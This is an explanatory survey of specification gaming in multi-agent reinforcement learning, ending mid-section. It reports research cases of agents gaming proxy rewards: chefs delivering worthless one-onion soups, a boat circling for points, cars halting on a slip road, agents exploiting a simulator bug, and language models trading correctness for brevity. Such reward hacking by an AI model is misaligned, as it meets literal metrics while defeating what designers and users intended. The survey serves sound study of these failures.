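# Specification gaming and misaligned proxy rewards in multi-agent reinforcement learning

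## Agents, rewards and intended outcomes: the background

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that chooses actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. A human designer decides how the reward is calculated, usually with an outcome for the whole group in mind. *Specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective without achieving the intended outcome.

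Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a test environment from the video game Overcooked. Two simulated cooks put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and serve it for 20 points. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained pairs of chefs in a kitchen where a counter separates them, so one has to pass the onions and dishes across and the other has to cook. The simulator's built-in reward function adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps: 3 points for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for a useful dish pickup and 5 for picking up a cooked soup. A chef can start the pot before the recipe is complete, and picking up the soup earns 5 points whether or not it matches the order. In 150 test episodes, the trained chefs delivered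 407 soups, all of them worthless, and 386 contained a single onion.

### Reward, return and discounting

In the simplest case there is one agent. At each time step it observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) note in their textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the agent usually doesn't know at first how the environment responds to actions or which rewards they bring. It has to learn this by trial and error. A reward scores the action the agent took but doesn't indicate which action would have been right.

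What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which lies between 0 and 1. One can read $\gamma = 0.95$ as a 5 per cent chance that the task ends after each step, or as a weight on future rewards. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ and $\gamma$ is below 1, the return cannot exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so policies can be compared even in tasks that never end.

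Distant rewards are hard to learn from because they are discounted and rarely reached. Urgun and Gungor used $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 per cent of its value. But before the discount matters, the agents have to complete the whole sequence of onions, cooking, dish and delivery by chance. When Urgun and Gungor rewarded their chefs only for deliveries, the average return after training was 0.0 in all five runs. Designers therefore add *shaping rewards*, extra rewards for events that should come before success, such as the 5 points for picking up a soup.

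### The Markov game

With several learners the single-agent model breaks down, because it treats everyone else as a fixed part of the scenery. Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the replacement that the field still uses. Littman worked with two agents whose goals were directly opposed; the general form allows any number of agents and any mixture of goals. With local observations added, a Markov game consists of:

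- $I = \{1, \dots, n\}$, the agents;
- $S$, the possible states, with $\mu(s)$ the probability that play begins in state $s$;
- $A_i$, the actions open to agent $i$; one action from each agent makes up a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that joint action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- $R_i(s, a, s')$, the reward agent $i$ receives for that transition;
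- $O_i$, the observations agent $i$ can receive, with $\Omega_i(o_i \mid a, s')$ the probability that it receives $o_i$ once joint action $a$ has led to $s'$;
- $\gamma$, the discount factor.

"Markov" means that the next state and the rewards depend only on the present state and joint action. In the kitchen, a state records where the chefs stand, what they hold and what is in the pots. Each chef has six actions: four moves, waiting, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the chef is facing.

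An observation may leave out a good deal of the state. A robot sees the shelves near it and misses the rest of the warehouse. It therefore pays for an agent to remember, and agent $i$'s policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action in light of $h_i$, everything the agent has observed so far. The policies of all the agents together form the *joint policy* $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$. Since each agent acts on its own history only, the probability of a joint action is a product, $\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. Agent $i$'s expected return is

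$$U_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over all the ways play can unfold under $\pi$. The whole joint policy appears on the right-hand side, yet agent $i$ controls only its own part of it. There is in general no such thing as the best policy for one agent taken alone.

Under a *shared reward*, the functions $R_i$ are identical, so every agent on the team receives the same number. Under *individual rewards*, each agent has its own function. Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the difference with a foraging game in which the designer can give +1 to every agent whenever anyone collects an item, or only to the agents that took part in collecting it. Individual rewards may be fully opposed, as in a two-player contest, or may partly overlap.

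How shaping rewards are divided can decide whether a team works at all. Urgun and Gungor compared two ways of assigning the same shaping rewards in the kitchen. When the chefs split each reward equally, the average return from deliveries was 65.6, or a little over three correct soups per episode. When each reward went only to the chef who performed the rewarded action, the average was 0.4, or one correct soup in fifty episodes. Under the second scheme, the chef who supplies the onions gets no reward when the other chef puts one in the pot. The effect requires a learning algorithm that keeps the agents' rewards separate, because adding them into a single team reward loses the information about who received what.

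### Nash equilibrium

Since each agent's best policy depends on the others', researchers need some notion of where learning might come to rest. The usual one is the *Nash equilibrium*: a joint policy from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. In symbols, for every agent $i$ and every alternative policy $\pi_i'$,

$$U_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \le U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of everyone except $i$.

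A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome. Suppose that, in the divided kitchen with rewards only for deliveries, the supplier never passes an onion and the cook never uses the pot. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the cook would have no onions to cook and the supplier's onions would pile up unused. Idleness is therefore a Nash equilibrium with a return of zero, even though both chefs would do better at a different equilibrium in which they cooperate. The definition also refers only to the rewards the agents actually receive, so a joint policy can satisfy it and still be useless to the designer.

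### Learning separately and learning together

*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) sorts multi-agent reinforcement learning methods by what information is available and when. At one extreme, a central controller trains on all agents' information and then chooses every agent's actions. This allows the closest coordination, but the controller needs reliable communication during execution, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

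At the other extreme, in *independent learning*, each agent runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of its environment. This is simple and scales well, but the other agents are learning too. An action that once earned a high reward may now earn a low one because a partner has changed. *SAT-MARL* (Ritz, Phan and colleagues, 2020) notes that this constant change removes the convergence guarantees of single-agent learning.

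The most common approach, *centralised training with decentralised execution*, lies in between. It uses any information available during training, typically in a simulator, and then leaves each agent to act alone. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan et al., 2019), the learning algorithm has access to the full state and every agent's history, but each agent's finished policy depends only on that agent's own history.

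Value decomposition is one way to do this when the reward is shared. The algorithm learns a team value $Q(h, a)$, which estimates the return from taking joint action $a$ after the agents' combined histories $h$, and computes it from local scores $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$. Value decomposition networks (VDN) add the scores, while QMIX combines them through a learned function that never decreases when a local score increases. In both methods, if each agent picks the action with its own highest score, the joint action has the highest estimated team value, so the agents don't need to communicate at run time.

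Amato adds that QMIX's form should fail where the right action for one agent depends on what another does at the same moment. A more important limit for specification gaming is that value decomposition splits up whatever reward the designer supplied. If that reward is given for making worthless soup, even a flawless decomposition will coordinate the team in making it.

### True objective, proxy reward and gaming

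The *true objective* is the outcome the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. The *proxy reward* is what the agents train on. In the kitchen the true objective is easy to state, namely correct soups delivered, and Urgun and Gungor measured it directly. The proxy for chef $i$ was

$$r_i^{\text{train}} = \frac{r^{\text{task}}}{n} + r_i^{\text{shape}}$$

an equal share of the delivery points plus that chef's shaping payments. The second term is where the trouble came in.

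*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) gives two reasons why designers often cannot avoid using proxies: the true objective may be achieved too rarely for an agent to learn from, as with the soup deliveries, or it may be hard to state precisely, as with politeness in conversation. In the second case, the written reward is nearly always a *partially specified reward*, one that omits some of what the designer requires.

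In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind give the standard definition of the resulting failure as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They place the fault in the specification and not in the learning algorithm, which optimised the objective it was given. They also concede that no objective test separates gaming from welcome ingenuity. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, played a move that its makers did not foresee, and the move startled experts and helped win the game. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the designer wanted, and the reward does not contain that information.

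The best-known single-agent case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the player scores points by hitting targets along the route. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on that score, on the assumption that it would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

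Writing ten years later, Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the targets had been elsewhere or the track had lacked a lagoon. The flaw was in the combination of score and course, so nobody could have found it by reading the scoring rule alone. Krakovna and colleagues likewise count the training environment as part of the specification. The problem persists in newer systems. The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collected range from game-playing agents, including StarCraft teams that let enemy shields recover in order to damage them again, to large models trained on internet data.

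The soup looks like a less clear case of gaming than the boat. Circling the lagoon was the better way for the boat to score, but a correct soup would have earned the cook 24 points (9 for the onions, 5 for the pickup and 10 as its share of the delivery), compared with 8 for a soup with one onion. Correct soups were also learnable, since pairs that Urgun and Gungor trained on a repaired reward averaged more than four per episode with the same amount of training. The chefs had therefore not found the best policy even by their own rewards. They had learned to collect a reward that was easy to reach, probably because the supplier had so little reason to pass a second and third onion. Their behavior combines gaming with poor learning, and formal definitions of a hackable reward help to distinguish the two.

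### What changes when the agents act alone

A designer with one agent has to write one reward for one outcome, but a designer with a team whose members act alone wants a collective outcome and has to write a reward for each agent. A reward that looks sensible for each agent may still lead the team away from that outcome. Urgun and Gungor found an example in a foraging task where two agents must load each item of food together. The hand-written reward function rewarded each agent for moving closer to its own nearest food. When the two agents' nearest foods differed, this could reward an agent for walking away from its partner. On steps that took the pair further from the food they could soonest reach together, this reward still averaged +0.056. Prohibitions have the same weakness. Ritz and colleagues give the example of several agents that must leave through one exit. Restricting individual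 moves may prevent collisions, but it gives the agents no incentive to take turns, and the result is deadlock.

The other agents are also part of the environment and so, on Krakovna and colleagues' broad view, part of the specification. Their behaviour emerges in training rather than being written by the designer, and it keeps changing, so a reward that is harmless with one partner may be exploitable with another.

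Partial observability also enlarges the problem, and Amato gives a rough count of how much. An agent with $|A_i|$ actions and $|O_i|$ possible observations, playing for $H$ steps, has about $|A_i|^{|O_i|^H}$ deterministic policies. With two actions, two observations and five steps, that is $2^{32}$, or some 4.3 billion, and a pair of such agents has about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ joint policies. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes essentially doubly exponential time, whereas a single agent with a full view needs only polynomial time. A designer therefore cannot search the whole space for joint policies that a reward might favour by accident.

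Rewards may also depend on facts that the agents never observe. Suppose a designer penalizes a warehouse robot for every collision, including collisions with robots outside its field of view. The robot cannot learn to avoid robots it cannot detect, but it can learn to stay out of the aisles where it is often penalized, which may be the aisles where it needs to work.

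## Which group failures count as specification gaming

The chefs' worthless soup was partly specification gaming and partly poor learning. A formal definition of a hackable reward helps distinguish the two, as does a comparison with other kinds of group failure.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wrote their definition for a single agent. It fits a team with a shared reward if one reads "policy" as "joint policy". The definition compares two reward functions: the proxy, and the true objective expressed as a reward, even if nobody has written it down. Let $U_P(\pi)$ be the expected return of joint policy $\pi$ under the proxy and $U_T(\pi)$ its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of joint policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

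$$U_P(\pi) < U_P(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad U_T(\pi) > U_T(\pi').$$

The proxy and true rewards are hackable if moving from some policy $\pi$ to another policy $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues deliberately did not require either policy to be optimal, because learning algorithms often stop well short of the best policy. In the kitchen, at roughly 8 points a soup, the trained chefs earned about 22 points per episode. A slow pair that delivered one correct soup every two episodes would have earned about 17. The kitchen reward was therefore hackable, even though fast and correct cooking would have earned more than either pair.

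In a hypothetical warehouse, two robots share a reward of one point per parcel scan, but their designer wants parcels delivered. Each robot can deliver a parcel or pass it to the other, and every hand-over triggers a scan.

| | Partner delivers | Partner passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot delivers** | proxy 4, true 4 | proxy 1, true 1 |
| **Robot passes** | proxy 1, true 1 | proxy 6, true 0 |

The pair of rewards is hackable, since moving from joint delivery to joint passing raises the proxy return from 4 to 6 and cuts the true return from 4 to 0. Joint delivery and joint passing are also both Nash equilibria under the proxy. If only one robot switches, the team's proxy return falls to 1 in either case, so neither robot can game the reward by itself. A tester who tried one robot at a time with an honest partner would find that passing lowers the proxy return, and might wrongly approve the reward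 for use.

Suppose the partner passes with probability $q$. Passing then earns $6q + (1-q) = 1 + 5q$ on average and delivering earns $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$, so passing is better only when $q$ exceeds 3/8. Robots that start out mostly delivering, and that learn independently, will go on delivering. A central controller that picks both actions at once compares 6 with 4 and chooses passing. Here better coordination makes gaming more likely. (Robots that start by tossing a coin are already past 3/8 and will drift into passing without any help.)

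### How rare a safe proxy is

Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point of true reward. Suppose first that the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 versus 0) but less true reward (1 versus 2).

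If the robot can randomise, the two-room proxy is hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, on six days in ten, averages 0.6 a day under both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen daily and the bedroom every other day averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Restricting the set to policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help.

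For finite sets of policies, such as the deterministic policies in the problems they consider, Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one other reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original proof used without stating. If each policy is represented as a point given by how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on a single line.

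A team under a central controller is a single agent whose actions are joint actions, so these theorems apply to it directly. Decentralised agents have fewer joint policies available, because each acts on its own observations. Removing policies can remove hackable pairs but cannot create any. This restriction did not protect the parcel robots, because they can follow "always pass" and "always deliver" without communicating.

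Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts any policy with a low proxy return and a high true return, including policies that no training run would reach. They add that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical, also notes that it is strict, and applies it to a set containing only the best policy under the learned reward and a reference policy.

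*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. In this definition, a reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward across the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. This excludes trivial cases, such as calling the negative of the true reward a "proxy", and sets a threshold for how bad the outcome has to be.

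However, whether a measure counts as a proxy then depends on the base policy. If each parcel robot delivers nine times in ten, the correlation between scans and deliveries is 0.87, and scans look like an excellent measure. If each robot instead tosses a coin to decide whether to deliver, the correlation is zero and scans don't qualify as a proxy, even though the loophole is the same. When a team's members are still learning, it isn't obvious which joint behaviour should serve as the base.

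### Tests for telling failures apart

Several other failures can leave a team with an equally poor result. In a *coordination failure*, agents with compatible rewards settle on joint behaviour that scores badly even by those rewards. In a *social dilemma*, each agent's reward favours actions that leave the group worse off, as when everyone overharvests a shared stock. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions. A bug in the environment can also let agents collect reward in ways that the real task would not allow.

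| Failure | Is the proxy return high? | Is the true return low? | Would one central controller with the same reward do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coordination failure | No | Yes | No |
| Social dilemma | No, if one adds up the agents' rewards | Yes | No, if it maximises the sum |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Only in training | Yes, in new conditions | No, if it optimises the reward in the new conditions |
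| Bug in the environment | Yes, in the simulator | Yes, by the designer's standard | Yes |

"High" and "low" are most naturally judged against what the intended behaviour would earn. The parcel robots pass easily, earning 6 where the intended behaviour would earn 4. The chefs do not pass, because a controller that fully optimised the kitchen rewards would have cooked three-onion soup. Their reward was hackable, but they failed largely because they coordinated poorly.

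### Coordination failure in the climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the *climbing game*, the standard example of a coordination failure. Two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the same payoff. The payoffs below come from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020), with the rows in a different order.

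| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b | Agent 2: c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: b** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: c** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a), but at the start of training each agent's partner acts at random. Agent 1's average reward is then −6.3 for a, −7.7 for b and 3.7 for c. Action c also has the highest average for agent 2, so both agents move to c and receive a reward of 5. If they keep exploring a little, agent 2 learns that b gives 6 against c, agent 1 then switches to b as well, and the reward rises to 7. They stay there because the first agent to try a would bring the team's reward down to −30.

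*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same climb from c to b and attributes it to the usual cause, *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more reward on average when the partner's action is arbitrary. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calculates the threshold in a simpler game, where the team earns 3 if both agents choose A and loses 6 if only one does. Choosing A gives the higher expected reward only if the partner chooses it with probability above 2/5. With three actions and random exploration, the partner chooses A a third of the time, slightly below this threshold.

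The climbing game also provides evidence for the central-controller test. In *AgentMixer* (2024), most of the methods compared got stuck at a suboptimal joint action. The two that found the best one were a centralised policy in which the second agent sees the first agent's choice before making its own, and AgentMixer itself, which trains a coordinated joint policy and then derives separate policies from it.

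Centralised training alone isn't enough, however. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested agents trained with a *critic*, a component that estimates how good actions are, that had access to the full joint action. The critic could represent all nine payoffs correctly, but the agents still converged on (c, c) because each agent's update averaged over its partner's current behaviour. So the test has to be defined in terms of a controller that *chooses* joint actions.

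One family of remedies makes learners optimistic. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea from early methods that softened the effect of bad outcomes to recent ones that bias updates towards high estimates. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023), the optimistic version earned 275 in the repeated climbing game, while the others earned 150 to 175. Over the usual 25 rounds, that is 11 points a round against 6 to 7. *QSIM* (2026) uses the same game to test whether a new method can escape local optima.

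These experiments could not reveal gaming, because the payoff in the climbing game is the objective. In the parcel example, the same remedy backfires. An extremely optimistic agent, which credits each action with its best possible outcome, values passing at 6 and delivering at 4 whatever its partner usually does, so it prefers to pass. Caution can therefore keep agents from a bad equilibrium with a high reward as well as from a good one.

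### A correct reward and a misleading partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed each episode. It was rewarded for each correct visit and penalised for each wrong one. During training, it was sometimes accompanied by an expert bot that knew the order and might vanish partway through. The agent learned to follow the bot, memorise the route and carry on alone. The reward had no term for following the bot, although the designers added a separate training signal for predicting the bot's position.

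The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent still followed it, incurring repeated penalties and scoring far below a random policy. Its observations included its past rewards, so it could have noticed the problem. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that it repeated the wrong route even after the anti-expert had left. The researchers found this unsurprising because the agent had met only near-perfect experts in training.

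Following the anti-expert cannot be specification gaming, because the agent's reward was correct and its return was very poor. It was also not a simple breakdown, because the agent had to navigate skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent, which Shah and colleagues classify as a failure of capability. Getting stuck did less damage than following the anti-expert.

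The proposed fix is to train with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. Shah and colleagues tested more varied training in another game, CoinRun, and it prevented the failure there. But it is hard to predict which kinds of variety will matter. The sphere experiment is also barely multi-agent, since the partner was a scripted bot that learned nothing. Partners change routinely in a team where every agent learns, or where an operator swaps in a newly trained member. An agent's habit of relying on its partners may then fail even though no one has changed the reward.

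### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

A case from the Atari game *Riverraid* seems to count as gaming by every test in the table. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running, so they kept collecting reward for surviving without shooting.

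Krakovna and colleagues would call this specification gaming, because they count the environment as part of the specification. Dharna and colleagues distinguish agents that game a training signal from agents that break the intended constraints of their environment. This distinction is useful because the two problems need different repairs. If a designer fixes the simulator and retrains with the same reward, and the behaviour disappears, the environment was at fault.

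*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the distinction a mathematical form. It holds the reward fixed and compares two versions of the environment's dynamics, such as a simulator and the real world. They are *exploitable* if some policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. The definition follows Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability, with dynamics in place of rewards. Every exploitable case can be translated into a hackable one by constructing a second reward that reverses the ranking of the same two policies in a single environment, but the reverse translation can fail. Finite policy sets allow non-trivial pairs of rewards that are unhackable, whereas on some finite sets every non-trivial pair of dynamics is exploitable.

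In a team, the dynamics include the other agents. If a simulated partner always accepts a hand-over but a real partner sometimes refuses, the simulator's dynamics are wrong, however good the reward is. Errors in the reward and errors in the dynamics are not always easy to distinguish. In a hide-and-seek game that Pan and colleagues mention, hiders learned to run away endlessly because nothing penalized leaving the play area. Either a penalty (a change to the reward) or a wall (a change to the dynamics) would have stopped them.

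### Three kinds of misspecified reward

Pan and colleagues sort flawed proxies into three kinds, which they illustrate with traffic:

- *Misweighting*: the proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. For example, it may penalise hard acceleration too little compared with commuting time.
- *Ontological* misspecification: the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same idea, such as average speed in place of average commuting time.
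- Misspecified *scope*: the proxy measures the right thing over too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

They built nine such proxies across four simulated tasks: traffic, pandemic policy, *Riverraid* and insulin dosing. Then they made the agents more capable, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some network size, as the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

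The best-known switch in behavior between small and larger networks occurred at a highway merge. The proxy was the average speed of all vehicles, and the true objective concerned commuting time. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway kept moving quickly, but it left the people on the slip road stuck.

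These results are from 2022, and the networks were tiny by today's standards. The policy that Pan and colleagues chose as a trustworthy reference for this task had one hidden layer of four units. Greater capability was also not always harmful. In *Riverraid*, larger networks flew better and raised both the proxy and the game score, except for the agents that found the bug.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect the switch without access to the true reward, by comparing a new policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector they tested scored below 60 per cent on at least one task, where guessing would score 50.

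In the traffic case, a single policy received the observations from all the automated cars it controlled and set the acceleration of each one. The case therefore shows a central controller gaming a reward through several vehicles, and is not evidence about independent agents. It meets the third test in the table directly, but leaves open whether separately trained drivers would learn the same exploit. They might well do so, since one stationary car can block a slip road without help from the others.

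Laidlaw and colleagues later reproduced the case with their own training runs. On their measure of true reward, where closer to zero is better, the policy trained on average speed scored −57,380. The base policy, which imitates human driving, scored −2,280, and a policy trained on the true reward scored −930. The replication is only partly independent, because it reused Pan's simulator and some of the settings, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned others to make sure that hacking occurred. It confirms that the behaviour is real and severe, but provides little evidence of how often it would arise without that tuning.

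The two teams also found opposite correlations between speed and commuting time. Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation in this one environment, using policies from their own training runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one under human-like driving. Both can be right because the correlation depends on whose driving is sampled, and speed is a fair measure of traffic flow only if cars don't stop on the slip road.

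This suggested rewarding speed while penalising the policy for entering situations that the base policy rarely visits. The best version raised the true reward to −1,150, about twice as good as human-like driving. A simpler penalty, which compares only the probabilities of actions, did nearly as well in traffic, at −1,290, but did not meaningfully improve on the base policy in the insulin and pandemic tasks, where small changes in action can add up to very different states. All these figures use the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer without access to the true reward could not choose it that way. When the penalty was too weak, the traffic policy still scored around −55,000 or worse.

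### Adding up rewards that are each sound

Each of Pan's proxies contained a mistake that a careful designer might have spotted. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show that a combined reward can go wrong even when each of its terms is reasonable. They trained language models on the sum of a reward for correct answers and a reward for some other quality, such as brevity. One test problem asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, which is 4. A model trained on correctness alone worked out the answer in 205 tokens (pieces of words). The model trained on the sum used eight tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1.

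The underlying argument is short. Suppose a model can aim for brevity or for correctness. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a response satisfies both rewards at once. Apart from such joint successes, aiming for brevity always earns the brevity point, while aiming for correctness earns the correctness point only with probability $\rho$, because the problems are hard. If each reward is worth one point, the expected advantage of aiming for brevity is

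$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho).$$

This advantage is positive unless one of the two probabilities equals 1. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.9$ it is only 0.09, yet Li and colleagues proved that an idealised, averaged version of the training process ends with the model always aiming for brevity. This result holds from any starting point and for any rule for combining the rewards that treats them alike.

Whether this outcome counts as hacking depends on what the designer values. Suppose a correct answer is worth $w_P$ to the designer and a short one is worth $w_A$, with $w_P > w_A$. Then the outcome is hacking exactly when $\rho w_P > w_A$. If the designer cares a great deal about brevity and the model rarely solves the problems, the outcome is roughly what the designer asked for.

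This failure seems to be more than misweighting of the brevity reward. A small enough weight would work in the simple model, but in the experiments a lower weight only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. A likely reason is that $\rho$ varies from problem to problem, so no single weight suits them all.

Li and colleagues instead propose a gate that gives the model credit for brevity only if its answer is correct. On one model, Qwen3-4B, the gate raised the share of problems solved within four attempts from 0.220 to 0.581. Responses were still 44 per cent shorter than after training on correctness alone.

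The experiments tested single language models, not teams. But designers often build team rewards by adding terms together, and the argument requires only that one term be easier to earn than the one that matters. For example, if warehouse robots earn points for deliveries and for saving battery, they can always earn the battery points by standing still.

### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) gives the broadest catalogue of ways interacting agents fail. Manheim defines these failures by their effect on the agent that suffers, which could do well in some scenarios but acts against its own interests because of what other agents do. This definition covers much more than specification gaming. The paper is conceptual and supports its five failure modes with toy models and real-world examples instead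 of experiments.

*Accidental steering* occurs when several agents together push a system into a region where their metrics stop tracking their goals. In one toy model, each agent $i$ raises its own quantity $x_i$. The goal improves as the total rises to a threshold, then turns sharply negative beyond it. With a threshold of 10, three agents at 3 each are safe. If each moves up to 4, every metric improves, but the total reaches 12 and the goal turns negative. This fully counts as specification gaming, since a central controller set to raise the same three numbers would also cross the threshold. Manheim's Amazon example fits less well. Two pricing programs reacted to each other until a biology book cost tens of millions of dollars, but both followed fixed rules and neither was optimising anything.

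In a *coordination failure*, agents clash even though their goals are compatible, and this can happen even when their goals are identical. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, which leaves them less money for using it. Scientists lose research time in the same way when they compete for grants. This is not specification gaming, because a single controller of all the agents would have no reason to bid against itself.

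In *adversarial optimisation*, an opponent exploits weaknesses it understands in a victim's metric. If the victim picks the option with the highest measured value and the measurements are noisy, the opponent can steer it towards options whose measured value is high but whose real value is low. Financial traders do something similar when they trade to start a price movement that other traders' systems will chase. The victim's specification is at fault because its proxy is high while its true return is low, but the opponent may be doing exactly what its own designer wanted. Whether this counts as gaming depends on whose objective one takes as the true one.

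*Input spoofing and filtering* means feeding the victim false evidence or hiding true evidence from it, for example with fake reviews or with orders that a trader places and cancels almost at once. The victim's reward may be flawless, but its beliefs about the world are wrong. The spoofing agent, however, may be gaming its own reward. A clear example is a seller's agent that is rewarded for high ratings and gets them by posting fake reviews.

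The last mode is *goal co-option*, in which an opponent controls the system that the victim runs on and alters the victim's reward, training labels or outputs. Skalse and colleagues treat an agent that corrupts its own reward signal as a special case of reward hacking. When an opponent corrupts the signal, the victim is optimising a reward that someone else has rewritten, not exploiting a loophole, and the remedy is better computer security.

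## One goal for the group, local goals for the agents

When a designer turns a group outcome into separate goals for the agents, part of the outcome may get lost. Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, modelled this loss and built two small gridworlds to show it. They had in mind industrial systems where AI components from different suppliers have to share a space without having been trained together.

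### Two approximations

The model starts from a *global specification* $F^*$, a true-or-false test of the whole system, such as "both robots reach their targets". Agents can't train on $F^*$ directly, because nobody can reliably work backwards from a joint outcome to the right action for each agent, and each agent sees only part of the state. The designer therefore writes a *local specification* $\hat F_i$ for each agent $i$, mostly by choosing its reward and observations. A learning algorithm then searches for a policy $\pi_i$ that satisfies $\hat F_i$.

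Both steps are approximations. Splitting $F^*$ can lose requirements that concern the agents jointly, such as who goes first. The learned policy usually satisfies $\hat F_i$ only most of the time, or only under certain conditions. Imperfect learning is common to all machine learning, so Altmann and colleagues trace group failures mainly to the split. They also mention that $F^*$ itself may not capture what the designer wants, but they assume that it does.

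In their definition, a property of the system is *emergent* if

$$F(\pi_1 \otimes \dots \otimes \pi_N) \neq F(\pi_1) \wedge \dots \wedge F(\pi_N).$$

Here $F$ is a specification, $N$ is the number of agents and $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s policy. The symbol $\otimes$ combines the separate policies into a joint policy, and $\wedge$ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every agent satisfies $F$ on its own. The formula holds when the two sides have different truth values. For example, two robots may each reach their target when alone in the building but fail when they share it. Emergence in this sense can also be welcome, as when two robots can lift a crate only together. It is harmful when a system passes every local test $\hat F_i$ but fails $F^*$.

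### Chasing and blocking

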